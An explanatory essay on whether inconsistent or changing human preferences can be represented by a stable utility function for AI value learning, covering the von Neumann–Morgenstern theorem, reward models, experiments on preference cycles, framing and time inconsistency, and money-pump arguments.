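# Can inconsistent human preferences be modelled as a stable utility function?

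## What a utility function is, and the argument against giving people one

A utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have borrowed the idea from economics and decision theory. If a person's preferences fit such a function, an AI system could in principle learn it and then look for the option that scores highest. Whether people's preferences fit one is an old dispute. Psychologists and economists have collected many cases in which people choose inconsistently or change their minds without any visible pattern, and some critics conclude that people have no utility function for a machine to learn or maximise.

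### From comparisons to numbers

A person's *preference relation* is the set of their comparisons between options, which can be meals, jobs, medical treatments or whole futures. In each comparison, the person either prefers one option to the other or judges the two equally good. A *utility function* $u$ gives every option a number, with $u(A) > u(B)$ exactly when the person prefers A to B, and equal numbers for options the person finds equally good.

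Only a complete and transitive preference relation allows this. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they also like A at least as much as C.

Suppose someone prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup, and soup to curry. A utility function for this person would need

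$$u(\text{curry}) > u(\text{pasta}) > u(\text{soup}) > u(\text{curry}),$$

which makes curry's number greater than itself. No cleverer choice of numbers helps, because numbers run in a line and these *cyclic preferences* run in a circle.

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music is not necessarily indifferent between them. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should make them choose law, and for many people it would not. A single utility function cannot represent this inability to compare, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

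If a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function is easy to build. Each option's score is the number of options on the list, including itself, that the person likes no better than it. If the person prefers curry to pasta, then by transitivity every option counted in pasta's score is also counted in curry's. Curry's score also includes curry itself, which pasta's does not, so curry scores higher. The scores represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 900, 2 and 1. Infinite sets of options need a further condition, roughly that preferences make no sudden jumps.

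### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An order is not enough once results are uncertain. Whether to take pasta for certain or a coin flip between curry and soup depends on how much better curry is than pasta, and a bare ranking is silent on that. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that deals with such cases. They considered *lotteries*, options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability, and set four conditions on a person's preferences among them:

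- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences among lotteries do not run in circles, and indifference carries over in the same way.
- **Continuity.** If the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that the person likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** If the person prefers lottery L to lottery M, the preference survives when someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery N into both.

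A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(A_i)$, is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

The proof works by constructing the function. Suppose an eater whose preferences satisfy the axioms likes curry best, then pasta, then soup. We set $u(\text{curry}) = 1$ and $u(\text{soup}) = 0$. By continuity there is some probability, say 0.7, at which she is indifferent between pasta for certain and a gamble with that chance of curry and soup otherwise, so we set $u(\text{pasta}) = 0.7$. Now suppose she is offered a coin flip between pasta and soup. Independence lets us replace the pasta with the equivalent gamble, so the coin flip becomes a 35% chance of curry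 and a 65% chance of soup. Every lottery over the three meals reduces in this way to some chance of curry, with soup otherwise. She prefers the lottery with the higher chance of curry, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility (here $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$). The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

The theorem establishes that a utility function can represent a person's preferences, not that the person calculates with the function or has any notion of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves described utility modestly, saying they had more or less defined it as whatever makes it legitimate to take expectations. The theorem also doesn't show that real people satisfy the four axioms, or that they ought to. Nor does it include time. Someone might satisfy every axiom on Monday and again on Friday, but with a different ranking.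 The theorem would then yield two utility functions without relating one to the other.

It also leaves open whether breaking an axiom harms an agent, and people who know the theorem well disagree about this. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* is a forum post on the different ways AI safety researchers use the concept. In the comments, one person argued that only two of the axioms, completeness and the absence of cycles, bear on whether an agent can end up worse off whatever happens. Someone who violates independence may pay to throw a switch and then pay to throw it back, but on this commenter's account the loss is only as certain as the probabilities behind the bets. Another commenter replied that one agreed source of chance, such as a fair coin, is enough to construct the bets. The first commenter accepted this for agents whose beliefs and decisions separate cleanly, but doubted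 that all agents are like that. Either way, it takes a further argument to get from violating the axioms to being open to sure losses.

### What "stable" adds

A *stable utility function* is one utility function that fits a person's preferences across occasions, descriptions of the options, and times. This requires more than the axioms do. The person has to give the same answer to the same question on Tuesday and on Thursday. They also have to assign the same utility to an operation whether the surgeon says that 90 in 100 patients survive it or that 10 in 100 die.

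On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of a preference that reverses over time. Today he would prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one chocolate in 30 days, but when day 30 comes, he would rather have one chocolate immediately than wait a day for two. A utility function can represent either preference alone. But the two outcomes are the same in both cases, one chocolate on day 30 or two on day 31, and their ranking flips, so no single utility function over those outcomes can represent both preferences.

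A person's tastes can change and still fit a stable utility function. Someone who wants soup in winter and salad in summer has one steady set of preferences over combinations of meal and season, and one function fits them if each option's description includes the season. This works because the changes follow a pattern. If tastes shift with no pattern that anyone could specify beforehand, the only function that fits has a separate entry for every occasion, and such a function would fit any behaviour. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* mentions the general worry that seemingly anything can be described as a utility maximiser if the description is trivial enough. A stable function is worth having because it also covers choices the person has not made yet.

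### Learning the whole function

In *value learning*, an AI system uses people's behaviour, answers or feedback to infer what they want. One technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions, and trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's observed behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent appears to pursue. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah described the intuitive hope behind it, which is that an AI could look at what people say and do, figure out what they care about, and perhaps use the result as its utility function.

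Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the most ambitious version, in which an AI system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises its expected value. The function has to capture what people care about, so that a more capable system can achieve more of it than people could themselves. A system that only copied people well would just match human performance. For the sake of argument, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including observations of a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there. If the project failed under these assumptions, a shortage of data could not be the reason. Shah told a commenter that he meant to argue that the goal was difficult and probably the wrong one, and the series the post belongs to, *Value Learning*, later re-examines the whole case for utility functions.

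Methods in everyday use aim lower but lean on a similar assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward model, a scoring function $r$, to the comparisons. The usual formula for the probability that a person picks A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

This allows for a rater who wavers, because the lower-scoring answer still wins sometimes, but not for one whose usual choices form a circle. A probability above one half requires $r(A) > r(B)$, so a rater who usually picks curry over pasta, pasta over soup and soup over curry brings back the impossible inequalities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists inverse reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (which trains on the comparisons without a separate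 reward model) as methods that all assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) still described most AI systems in large-scale use as relying on a related assumption, that a system follows people's values by following their preferences.

### The irregularity objection

No single text seems to contain the whole argument against giving people a utility function. The numbered version below is reconstructed from papers and forum threads, and *irregularity objection* is just a convenient label for it.

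1. People's preferences are inconsistent at any given time, and they change irregularly over time.
2. Anyone with such preferences is *exploitable*, that is, open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
3. For an exploitable agent, nothing counts as what the agent is maximising or as what is best for it.
4. So value learning has no target.

Step 1 is a factual claim, and experiments on human choice bear on it. Step 2 rests on the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent with less than it began with. For example, the eater with circular tastes pays a penny to swap curry for soup, another to swap soup for pasta, and a third to swap pasta for curry, ending up with the original meal and three pennies fewer. But "such preferences" includes circles, gaps and changes of mind. These are different defects, if they are all defects, and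 a trading scheme that works against one may fail against another.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is in tension with step 2. The three pennies are a loss only if the eater would rather have them than not, and that is a preference, apparently a stable one. If nothing were better or worse for her, nobody could exploit her. A defender can answer that a stable preference for money doesn't determine which meal is best. That seems right, but it supports only the weaker claim that nothing counts as best *among the options in the circle*, not that nothing counts as best at all.

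Step 3 can also mean two things. It can be a claim about the person, that she is not optimising anything and so is not pursuing any goal, well or badly. Or it can be a claim about the AI, that it cannot optimise on her behalf because no outcome is better for her than another. A toddler who demands the red cup, then the blue one, then the red one again may not be optimising anything, but her parents can still be confident that she would be better off with a nap. Conversely, an addict may consistently pursue the next dose, but few people would say that an assistant does him good by fetching it.

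Value learning can work only if the claim about the AI is false. It can still work if the claim about the person is true, but it becomes harder to say what would be better for her. The usual way to find out is to watch what she does and ask what she is trying to achieve. If she isn't trying to achieve anything in particular, the designers have to take the standard from somewhere else and say where.

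### Who has voiced it

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes several hypotheses that often appear together, two of which are about people. The "human utility hypothesis" holds that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences for AI safety research. The other, which concerns the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, holds that any given person's values would converge on some utility function, given enough time and resources for reflection. Someone can reject the claim about present preferences and accept the claim about *idealised preferences*, the ones a person would have under specified better conditions. The irregularity objection, as it stands, is aimed at present preferences.

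The post's author thought the main argument for the human utility hypothesis was that most of economics depends on it. A commenter offered better ones. Utility theory describes what people can coherently value on reflection, this commenter wrote, even if it describes their actual choices badly. The same comment contains the nearest thing in the thread to steps 3 and 4: "Arguably, you can't fully align with inconsistent preferences". But the commenter drew nearly the opposite moral from it. If no system could satisfy inconsistent preferences perfectly anyway, then little is lost by approximating them with a utility function. Another suggestion in the same comment was to treat one inconsistent person as a committee of consistent parts and to combine the parts' preferences as one would combine those of many people. (Later in the thread the commenter admitted to not fully believing these arguments.)

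The post's author asked why an AI couldn't be aligned with a person whose preferences are inconsistent. If someone's preferences are absurdly cyclical and an AI imitates that person perfectly, perhaps with faster thinking and more information, in what sense is the AI unaligned with the person? The commenter answered that imitation is the wrong test, since a person who wants coffee wants an AI to help make it, not to learn to drink it. Better tests would be whether the AI fights the person or disobeys requests that it understands and could carry out, and inconsistent preferences do seem to cause trouble there. This objection is vaguer than the claim that the AI has "no target", and it leaves room for an AI that serves an inconsistent person tolerably well.

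Other commenters in the thread were more pessimistic. One argued that inconsistent values do not even allow Pareto improvements, changes that are better by at least one of a person's values and worse by none, because any change makes things incomparable. He gave the example of a parent who loves his children and likes chocolate. The parent is much more likely to be fed up with his children than with chocolate at any given moment, so his liking for chocolate is more consistent, but he would still want an AI to give more weight to the children. The commenter concluded that alignment needs a systematic theory of what people get wrong, to decide which of their preferences an AI should respect. His example counts against the strong form of step 3, because he has no doubt about which preference matters more, though he lacks a rule for identifying it. Another commenter rejected the human utility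 hypothesis for alignment, but allowed that utility functions may model people well enough for other purposes.

Irregular change in preferences over time came up in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, pointed out that someone with different life experiences would end up with different values, so observing a person in simulated lives could not reveal one complete and consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, memories included. But he conceded that for anyone who thinks different experiences make a different person with different values, the whole framework of finding the true human utility function is doomed, along with any other scheme in which an AI optimises some expected utility. This argument goes from changing preferences to the failure of value learning without relying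 on any claim about exploitation.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Shah argued that a target exists. In theory, one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. An AI that missed this target might still do only slightly worse than perfectly. Shah found it very reasonable to assume that such a ranking exists, but someone who accepts step 1 has no reason to grant this unless the ranking comes from somewhere other than the person's actual preferences. A commenter made a related complaint, that "true utility function" and "best possible universe" are evaluative phrases whose meaning nobody knows how to spell out.

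The bluntest statement of the argument is in a statistics paper, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). Liu, Long and colleagues studied cycles in which a majority prefers each answer to the next, even though every individual rater is consistent. To isolate that problem, they assumed that each rater ranks all the answers in strict order. They ruled out individual cycles because a cycle would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". They offered no proof of this, since they were only explaining an assumption. After their first results, they remarked that people are typically not perfectly rational, and took this as a further reason to model pairwise preferences directly, without a reward function, rather than as a reason to give up.

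Whether it is impossible to align an AI with someone whose preferences are inconsistent depends on what alignment means. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum essay, observes that alignment is a relation between an AI system and whoever it serves, so what the human side is like affects what alignment amounts to in practice. The essay adds that it is unclear which relation people have in mind. In the strictest sense, an aligned AI only ever delivers an option to which the person prefers no available alternative. That is logically impossible for the eater with circular tastes when all three meals are on the menu, because she prefers soup to curry, pasta to soup, and curry to pasta. If alignment only requires the AI to bring whichever meal she orders, it is easy to achieve.

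## How human preferences depart from a stable ranking

The irregularity objection starts from the claim that people's preferences are inconsistent at any given time and change irregularly over time. Many experiments support something like this. But "inconsistent" can describe a shopper who wavers between two jackets, a patient swayed by the wording of a leaflet, or a convert who has permanently given up old values, and each poses a different problem for constructing a utility function. Sometimes no function fits the preferences, but more often the evidence only rules out a simple one, which scores outcomes (sums of money, meals, years of life) regardless of how they were described, what else was available, or when the person chose.

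### Answering the same question twice

A person's choices vary randomly if they answer the same question differently on different occasions, although nothing that matters to them has changed. The psychologist Amos Tversky considered this so ordinary that, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he defined preferring x to y as choosing x more than half the time. A utility function can easily accommodate this variation. It assigns the higher number to the option the person usually chooses, and a second rule converts the difference between the numbers into the probability of choosing each option. Developers use such a rule when they fit a reward model to people's comparisons.

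Someone who chooses inconsistently may have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes, or may have several rankings and move between them. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a test of the second possibility. Participants chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items, and the researchers checked whether the percentage of times each item was chosen over another could come from a shifting mixture of strict rankings. As the title indicates, people with damage to this region, low in the front of the brain, changed their answers, but their preferences did not form cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

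Random variation in a person's choices is compatible with a stable utility function if it consists of slips in acting on a fixed ranking. If the ranking itself changes, the person has a utility function at every moment but may not have a stable one. The percentage of times a person chooses each option often fits both explanations.

### Cycles, and whether they are real

Cyclic preferences are the clearest threat, because no assignment of numbers to the options can represent them. Tversky set out to produce some. He was not asking whether people's preferences are transitive in general, only whether an experimenter could get reliable cycles out of anyone, and he designed five gambles for the purpose:

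| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked much alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the bigger prize. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The discs for a and e looked clearly different, so he expected the same people to choose e over a for its better chance of winning, which would make their preferences circular.

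Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices already leaned this way. They returned once a week for five weeks, and by the end each had chosen between every pair of gambles 20 times. Other gambles were mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. In each session, they played one of their choices for real money.

Six of the eight participants had majority choices that contained a circle. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Five participants' circles were too pronounced to be chance, according to Tversky's statistical test. Another participant described choosing almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, taking the higher payoff when the difference in probability was small and the higher probability when it was large.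 When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show a cycle in their preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking on any given day is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the student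 combines the days, just as three voters with consistent rankings can produce a cyclical majority.

If a person always has some strict ranking, though possibly a different one each time, their choice percentages must still obey a rule. Let $P_{AB}$ be the share of occasions on which the person chooses A over B. Then for any three options

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time. Whenever they do, A also ranks above C, so $P_{AC}$ must be at least 80%. The adviser passes, since $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = 1$. A second adviser in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. He looks much more consistent but fails because 70% is below the required 80%.

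When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this rule to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants broke it, but only one broke it by more than chance could readily explain. Tversky's first participant, for example, broke it for six combinations of gambles, but the violations were small. With 20 choices per pair, someone who obeyed the rule could produce violations that large about a third of the time. Since Tversky had picked the eight for their tendency to make circular choices, one significant violation was weak evidence against the rule.

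They also repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without any screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with the prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student broke the rule significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. Two violations in 54 tests is about what one would expect by chance if nobody had cyclic preferences. In simulations with patterns drawn at random from all those that break the rule, the test detected 77%, although it would presumably detect fewer mild cycles.

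The dispute has continued. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) pooled Tversky's data with four replications, including the Illinois one. They tested a model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in probability, which can produce cycles. Of 116 participants, 26 had no usable data, mostly because the original experimenters had screened them out. For 41 of the others, the best-supported model implied circular majorities. For about 27, the evidence also favoured a model that broke the stricter rule. In the Illinois sample, the figures were only 4 and 1 out of 18. Ranyard and colleagues called support strong when the data were more than three times as probable under a model as under its rival. Many statisticians would call that level of support moderate.

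Response times offer another way to separate slips from cycles. People tend to choose slowly when two options are nearly tied, which is also when slips are most likely, so a circle of only fast choices is hard to attribute to error. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) found that 54% of the circular majorities in one existing dataset, and 90% in another, consisted of only fast choices. The paper also derived a stricter test. Under this test, x is truly preferred to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y, and more often for some limit. One participant's choices met this standard for every pair in a circle. He chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concluded that no transitive preference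 combined with noise could explain such a case. Their conclusion assumes that stronger preferences make for faster choices and that errors average out to zero, which are much weaker assumptions than those of earlier tests.

*Risky decision making* (2016) studied a different set of gambles, also designed to produce intransitive choices. Using a model that estimates each person's error rate from repeated questions, it found very few participants, if any, with truly intransitive preferences.

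Some people probably have real cycles in their preferences among carefully spaced options. The spacing matters a good deal. When Tversky showed 36 other students three versions of the gambles in a single session, 13 fitted the circular pattern with the original set, but only 6 did after he widened the gaps in probability. The gambles in these cycles also differ in expected value by at most 37 cents. These results don't show whether people have cycles among careers or medical treatments.

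### Wording, method and menu

Someone's preferences depend on framing if two descriptions of the same options lead them to choose differently. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years but carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation. Among respondents told how many patients would survive, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the same data as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

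The method of asking can matter as much as the wording. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets of roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the two bets in each pair and later named the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

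This *preference reversal* looks like a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If the prices are sincere, this person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5 in cash, and $5 in cash to the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the prizes when pricing bets and more on the odds when choosing between them. If so, the choices and the prices may each be free of cycles. One utility function can then fit the choices and another the prices, but no single function over the bets fits both. A value-learning AI system that learns from people's choices could therefore arrive at a different utility function from one that learns from their stated valuations.

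People's choice between two options can also depend on what else is on offer. In the *decoy effect*, an option becomes more popular when somebody adds a third option that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that such decoys raised the share choosing the favoured product by about nine percentage points on average. If everyone chose from a fixed ranking, adding an option could never increase the share choosing an existing one. The effect is easiest to produce when people compare products by numbers in a table. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them.

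A choice that depends on the menu is not always a mistake. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the medium slice if there is a larger one on the plate, and the small slice if there isn't. Her choices break the same rule as the decoy customers' choices, but a stable utility function fits them if the description of each option includes whether it is the largest slice. A function could also fit the cancer patients' choices if it scored "surgery, described by its survival rate" as its own option, but few patients would say that they care about the description for its own sake. These experiments therefore rule out a simple utility function for many people. Whether a more complicated one is worth having depends on whether the person values the added detail.

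### The Allais choices

In 1953, Maurice Allais devised choices that lead many people to violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options in equal proportion should not change which one a person prefers. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky put a version with smaller sums to 72 people in 1979. In the first problem, 82% chose 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. If everyone answered both problems, at least 65% must have made both of these choices, but Kahneman and Tversky reported 61%.

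 The two figures don't quite square, but on either of them most people gave this pair of answers.

No expected-utility function over sums of money allows it. If we set $u(0) = 0$, the first answer requires

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500),$$

and the second requires $0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400)$. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 taken out of both options, so independence demands the same answer to both. Many people evidently give extra weight to certainty.

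These answers are neither circular nor unstable. A person could give them every day for years, and a function that scores whole lotteries could represent them, for instance by counting the step from 99% to 100% as larger than other steps of the same size. But they cannot be represented by a function that scores each outcome and then weights the scores by probability. This matters for the ambitious version of value learning, in which the AI system is supposed to maximise an expected value.

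### Wanting it now

Preferences are time-inconsistent if a person ranks two dated outcomes one way in advance and the other way when the first date arrives, without having learned anything new. Suppose a person values a future reward by the formula

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + \text{delay in days}}.$$

A person who values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days would choose 50 now over 80 tomorrow, because the 80 is worth only $80/2 = 40$ to them. Ten days earlier, they would have chosen to wait for the 80, because the two rewards were then worth $50/11 \approx 4.5$ and $80/12 \approx 6.7$. Their preference switches when the smaller reward is two thirds of a day away. It would never switch if each day of waiting reduced a reward's value by the same proportion, because moving both rewards ten days further off would then reduce both values by the same factor.

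Richard Thaler found signs of such uneven discounting in 1981. He asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which correspond to annual discount rates of about 345%, 120% and 19%. Thaler's respondents answered hypothetical questions in one sitting, so he could not observe whether they changed their minds over time. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein tested for the reversal itself in 1995, using real rewards, and found it in nearly all participants.

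The formula in the example is a single function that fits the person's choices on every day if the options are defined by delay, as in "50 with no delay" and "80 after one day". If they are defined by date, as in "50 on the tenth of June", no single function fits, as with Shah's chocolates. An assistant deciding on the first of June whether to lock in the larger reward needs one ranking of the dated outcomes, but the person's choices give two different rankings.

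### Changed answers about kidneys

Unlike all this, a lasting change of values doesn't reverse. The person comes to care about something new, or stops caring about something old, and their later choices reflect the change. People seem to underestimate how much their values will change. In a 2013 study by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 for a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

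To observe changes as they happen, someone has to put the same questions to the same people repeatedly. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with moral choices about kidney transplants. Their participants, members of the public, saw pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient:

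- the number of dependent children
- the years of life that the patient would gain from a transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- the hours per week that the patient could work afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with no more than three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Two of these were easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. The other four were harder, with the features evenly split. The order of the features and the positions of the two patients changed each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 of these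 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

When participants faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The maximum possible is 50%. Answers were less stable when the comparison was hard for that participant, when the participant considered more features, and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues inferred that the instability was not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because a person with fixed values who sometimes makes mistakes would also make them most often when two patients were nearly tied.

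Better evidence of change comes from models that the researchers fitted to each participant's answers in each session, which predicted the participant's choices from the patients' features. They compared the predictions of different sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for agreement by chance. Sixty answers are not many for estimating the weights of eight features, so two models of the same person would make somewhat different predictions even if the person's preferences had not changed. But those differences should be no greater between distant sessions than between close ones, and agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12 but statistically significant, so there was some drift over two weeks, though not much in the group as a whole.

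Individuals differed a lot. The researchers split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. 147 participants were on the stable side of the median on both measures, 153 were on the unstable side on both, and 104 were on the stable side on only one. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, whether or not their models were stable. Those with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features in much the same way. Those who were unstable on both measures also used many features, but changed the weights they gave them considerably from session to session.

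Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained separately on each participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on average for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, did worse for all groups, and the gap between these two groups was 5 points. For participants who were unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse as the number of questions between the training data and the predicted choice increased. This trend was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

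None of this told the researchers which changes were changes of moral view. Take someone who weighs six features in the first session and two in the last. They may have been tired by then and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably go by the earlier answers. Or they may have worked out over several hundred choices that only two of the features ought to count, and then the later answers are the better guide. Both histories can produce exactly the same choices. The same goes for a participant whose weights keep shifting, who may have no settled view yet or may be thinking hard about each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices have to be supplemented with people's reasons. (Even with the reasons in hand, someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later values should count.)

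After a lasting change in preferences, a person needs a different utility function from the one that fitted before, even if they are perfectly consistent within every week. As with seasonal tastes, a single function can cover both periods only if the change follows a pattern, perhaps one tied to age or experience. The kidney study lasted two weeks and used hypothetical patients, so it provides little evidence about changes on the scale of a religious conversion or the birth of a child.

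### When people cannot compare

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe, because people who can't compare two things usually choose one anyway. In 1992, Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people whether they would buy or wait if a popular Sony CD player cost only $99 in a one-day sale. Two thirds said they would buy it, and 34% said they would wait to learn more. When the sale also included a better Aiwa player for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait. A natural explanation is that the second bargain left some people unable to decide. But people can also choose to wait because they think a difficult decision deserves more research, so the result at most suggests that some preferences are incomplete.

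If people do have such gaps, a single utility function won't fit their preferences, but a set of functions might. A person would then prefer one option to another only when every function in the set gives it the higher score. A gap is a less drastic failure than a cycle, because several rankings are compatible with everything the person prefers, while a cycle contradicts every possible ranking.

Most of the experiments on cycles did not let participants report indifference or a lack of preference. Regenwetter and colleagues pointed out this limitation, and noted that people who have no preference between gambles and pick more or less at random can easily produce circular majorities by accident. The kidney study also made participants name one patient every time, so some of the changed answers may have come from people who thought that neither patient had the better claim. One way to find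 out would be to improve one patient's case a little, as in the test of the slightly higher salary, say by adding an extra year of life from the transplant, and see whether that settles the choice.

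## Does inconsistency make an agent exploitable?

Step 2 of the irregularity objection is that anyone with inconsistent or irregularly changing preferences is exploitable. The usual argument for this is the money pump. It works best against people with cyclic preferences, but even they can avoid exploitation in more ways than the simple version of the argument accounts for. People who can't compare two careers, or who keep changing their minds about them, are harder to exploit, for different reasons.

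### A circle at a dollar a trade

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the first published money pump, from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year, and the dean can also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the small raise doesn't make up for the lost prestige, and she prefers the associate to the assistant one for the same reason. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the prestige. The dean in the story charges her $20 for each trade, though $1 would be enough to exploit her. Tversky's gamblers showed a similar pattern of preferences with prizes and probabilities.

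| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full professorship | assistant professorship | $1 |
| 2 | assistant professorship | associate professorship | $2 |
| 3 | associate professorship | full professorship | $3 |

She now has the contract she started with and $3 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can begin again, and ten rounds would cost her $30.

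The dean can exploit her only if she acts on each preference and pays to do so. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another does so by some margin, and so would accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. She also has to care about the dollar, or about something else the dean could take instead.

For the money pump to work, the professor must not look ahead, either. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the agent in the standard pump implicitly believes each choice is its last. A professor who remembered the first two trades, or knew about the third, might well behave differently.

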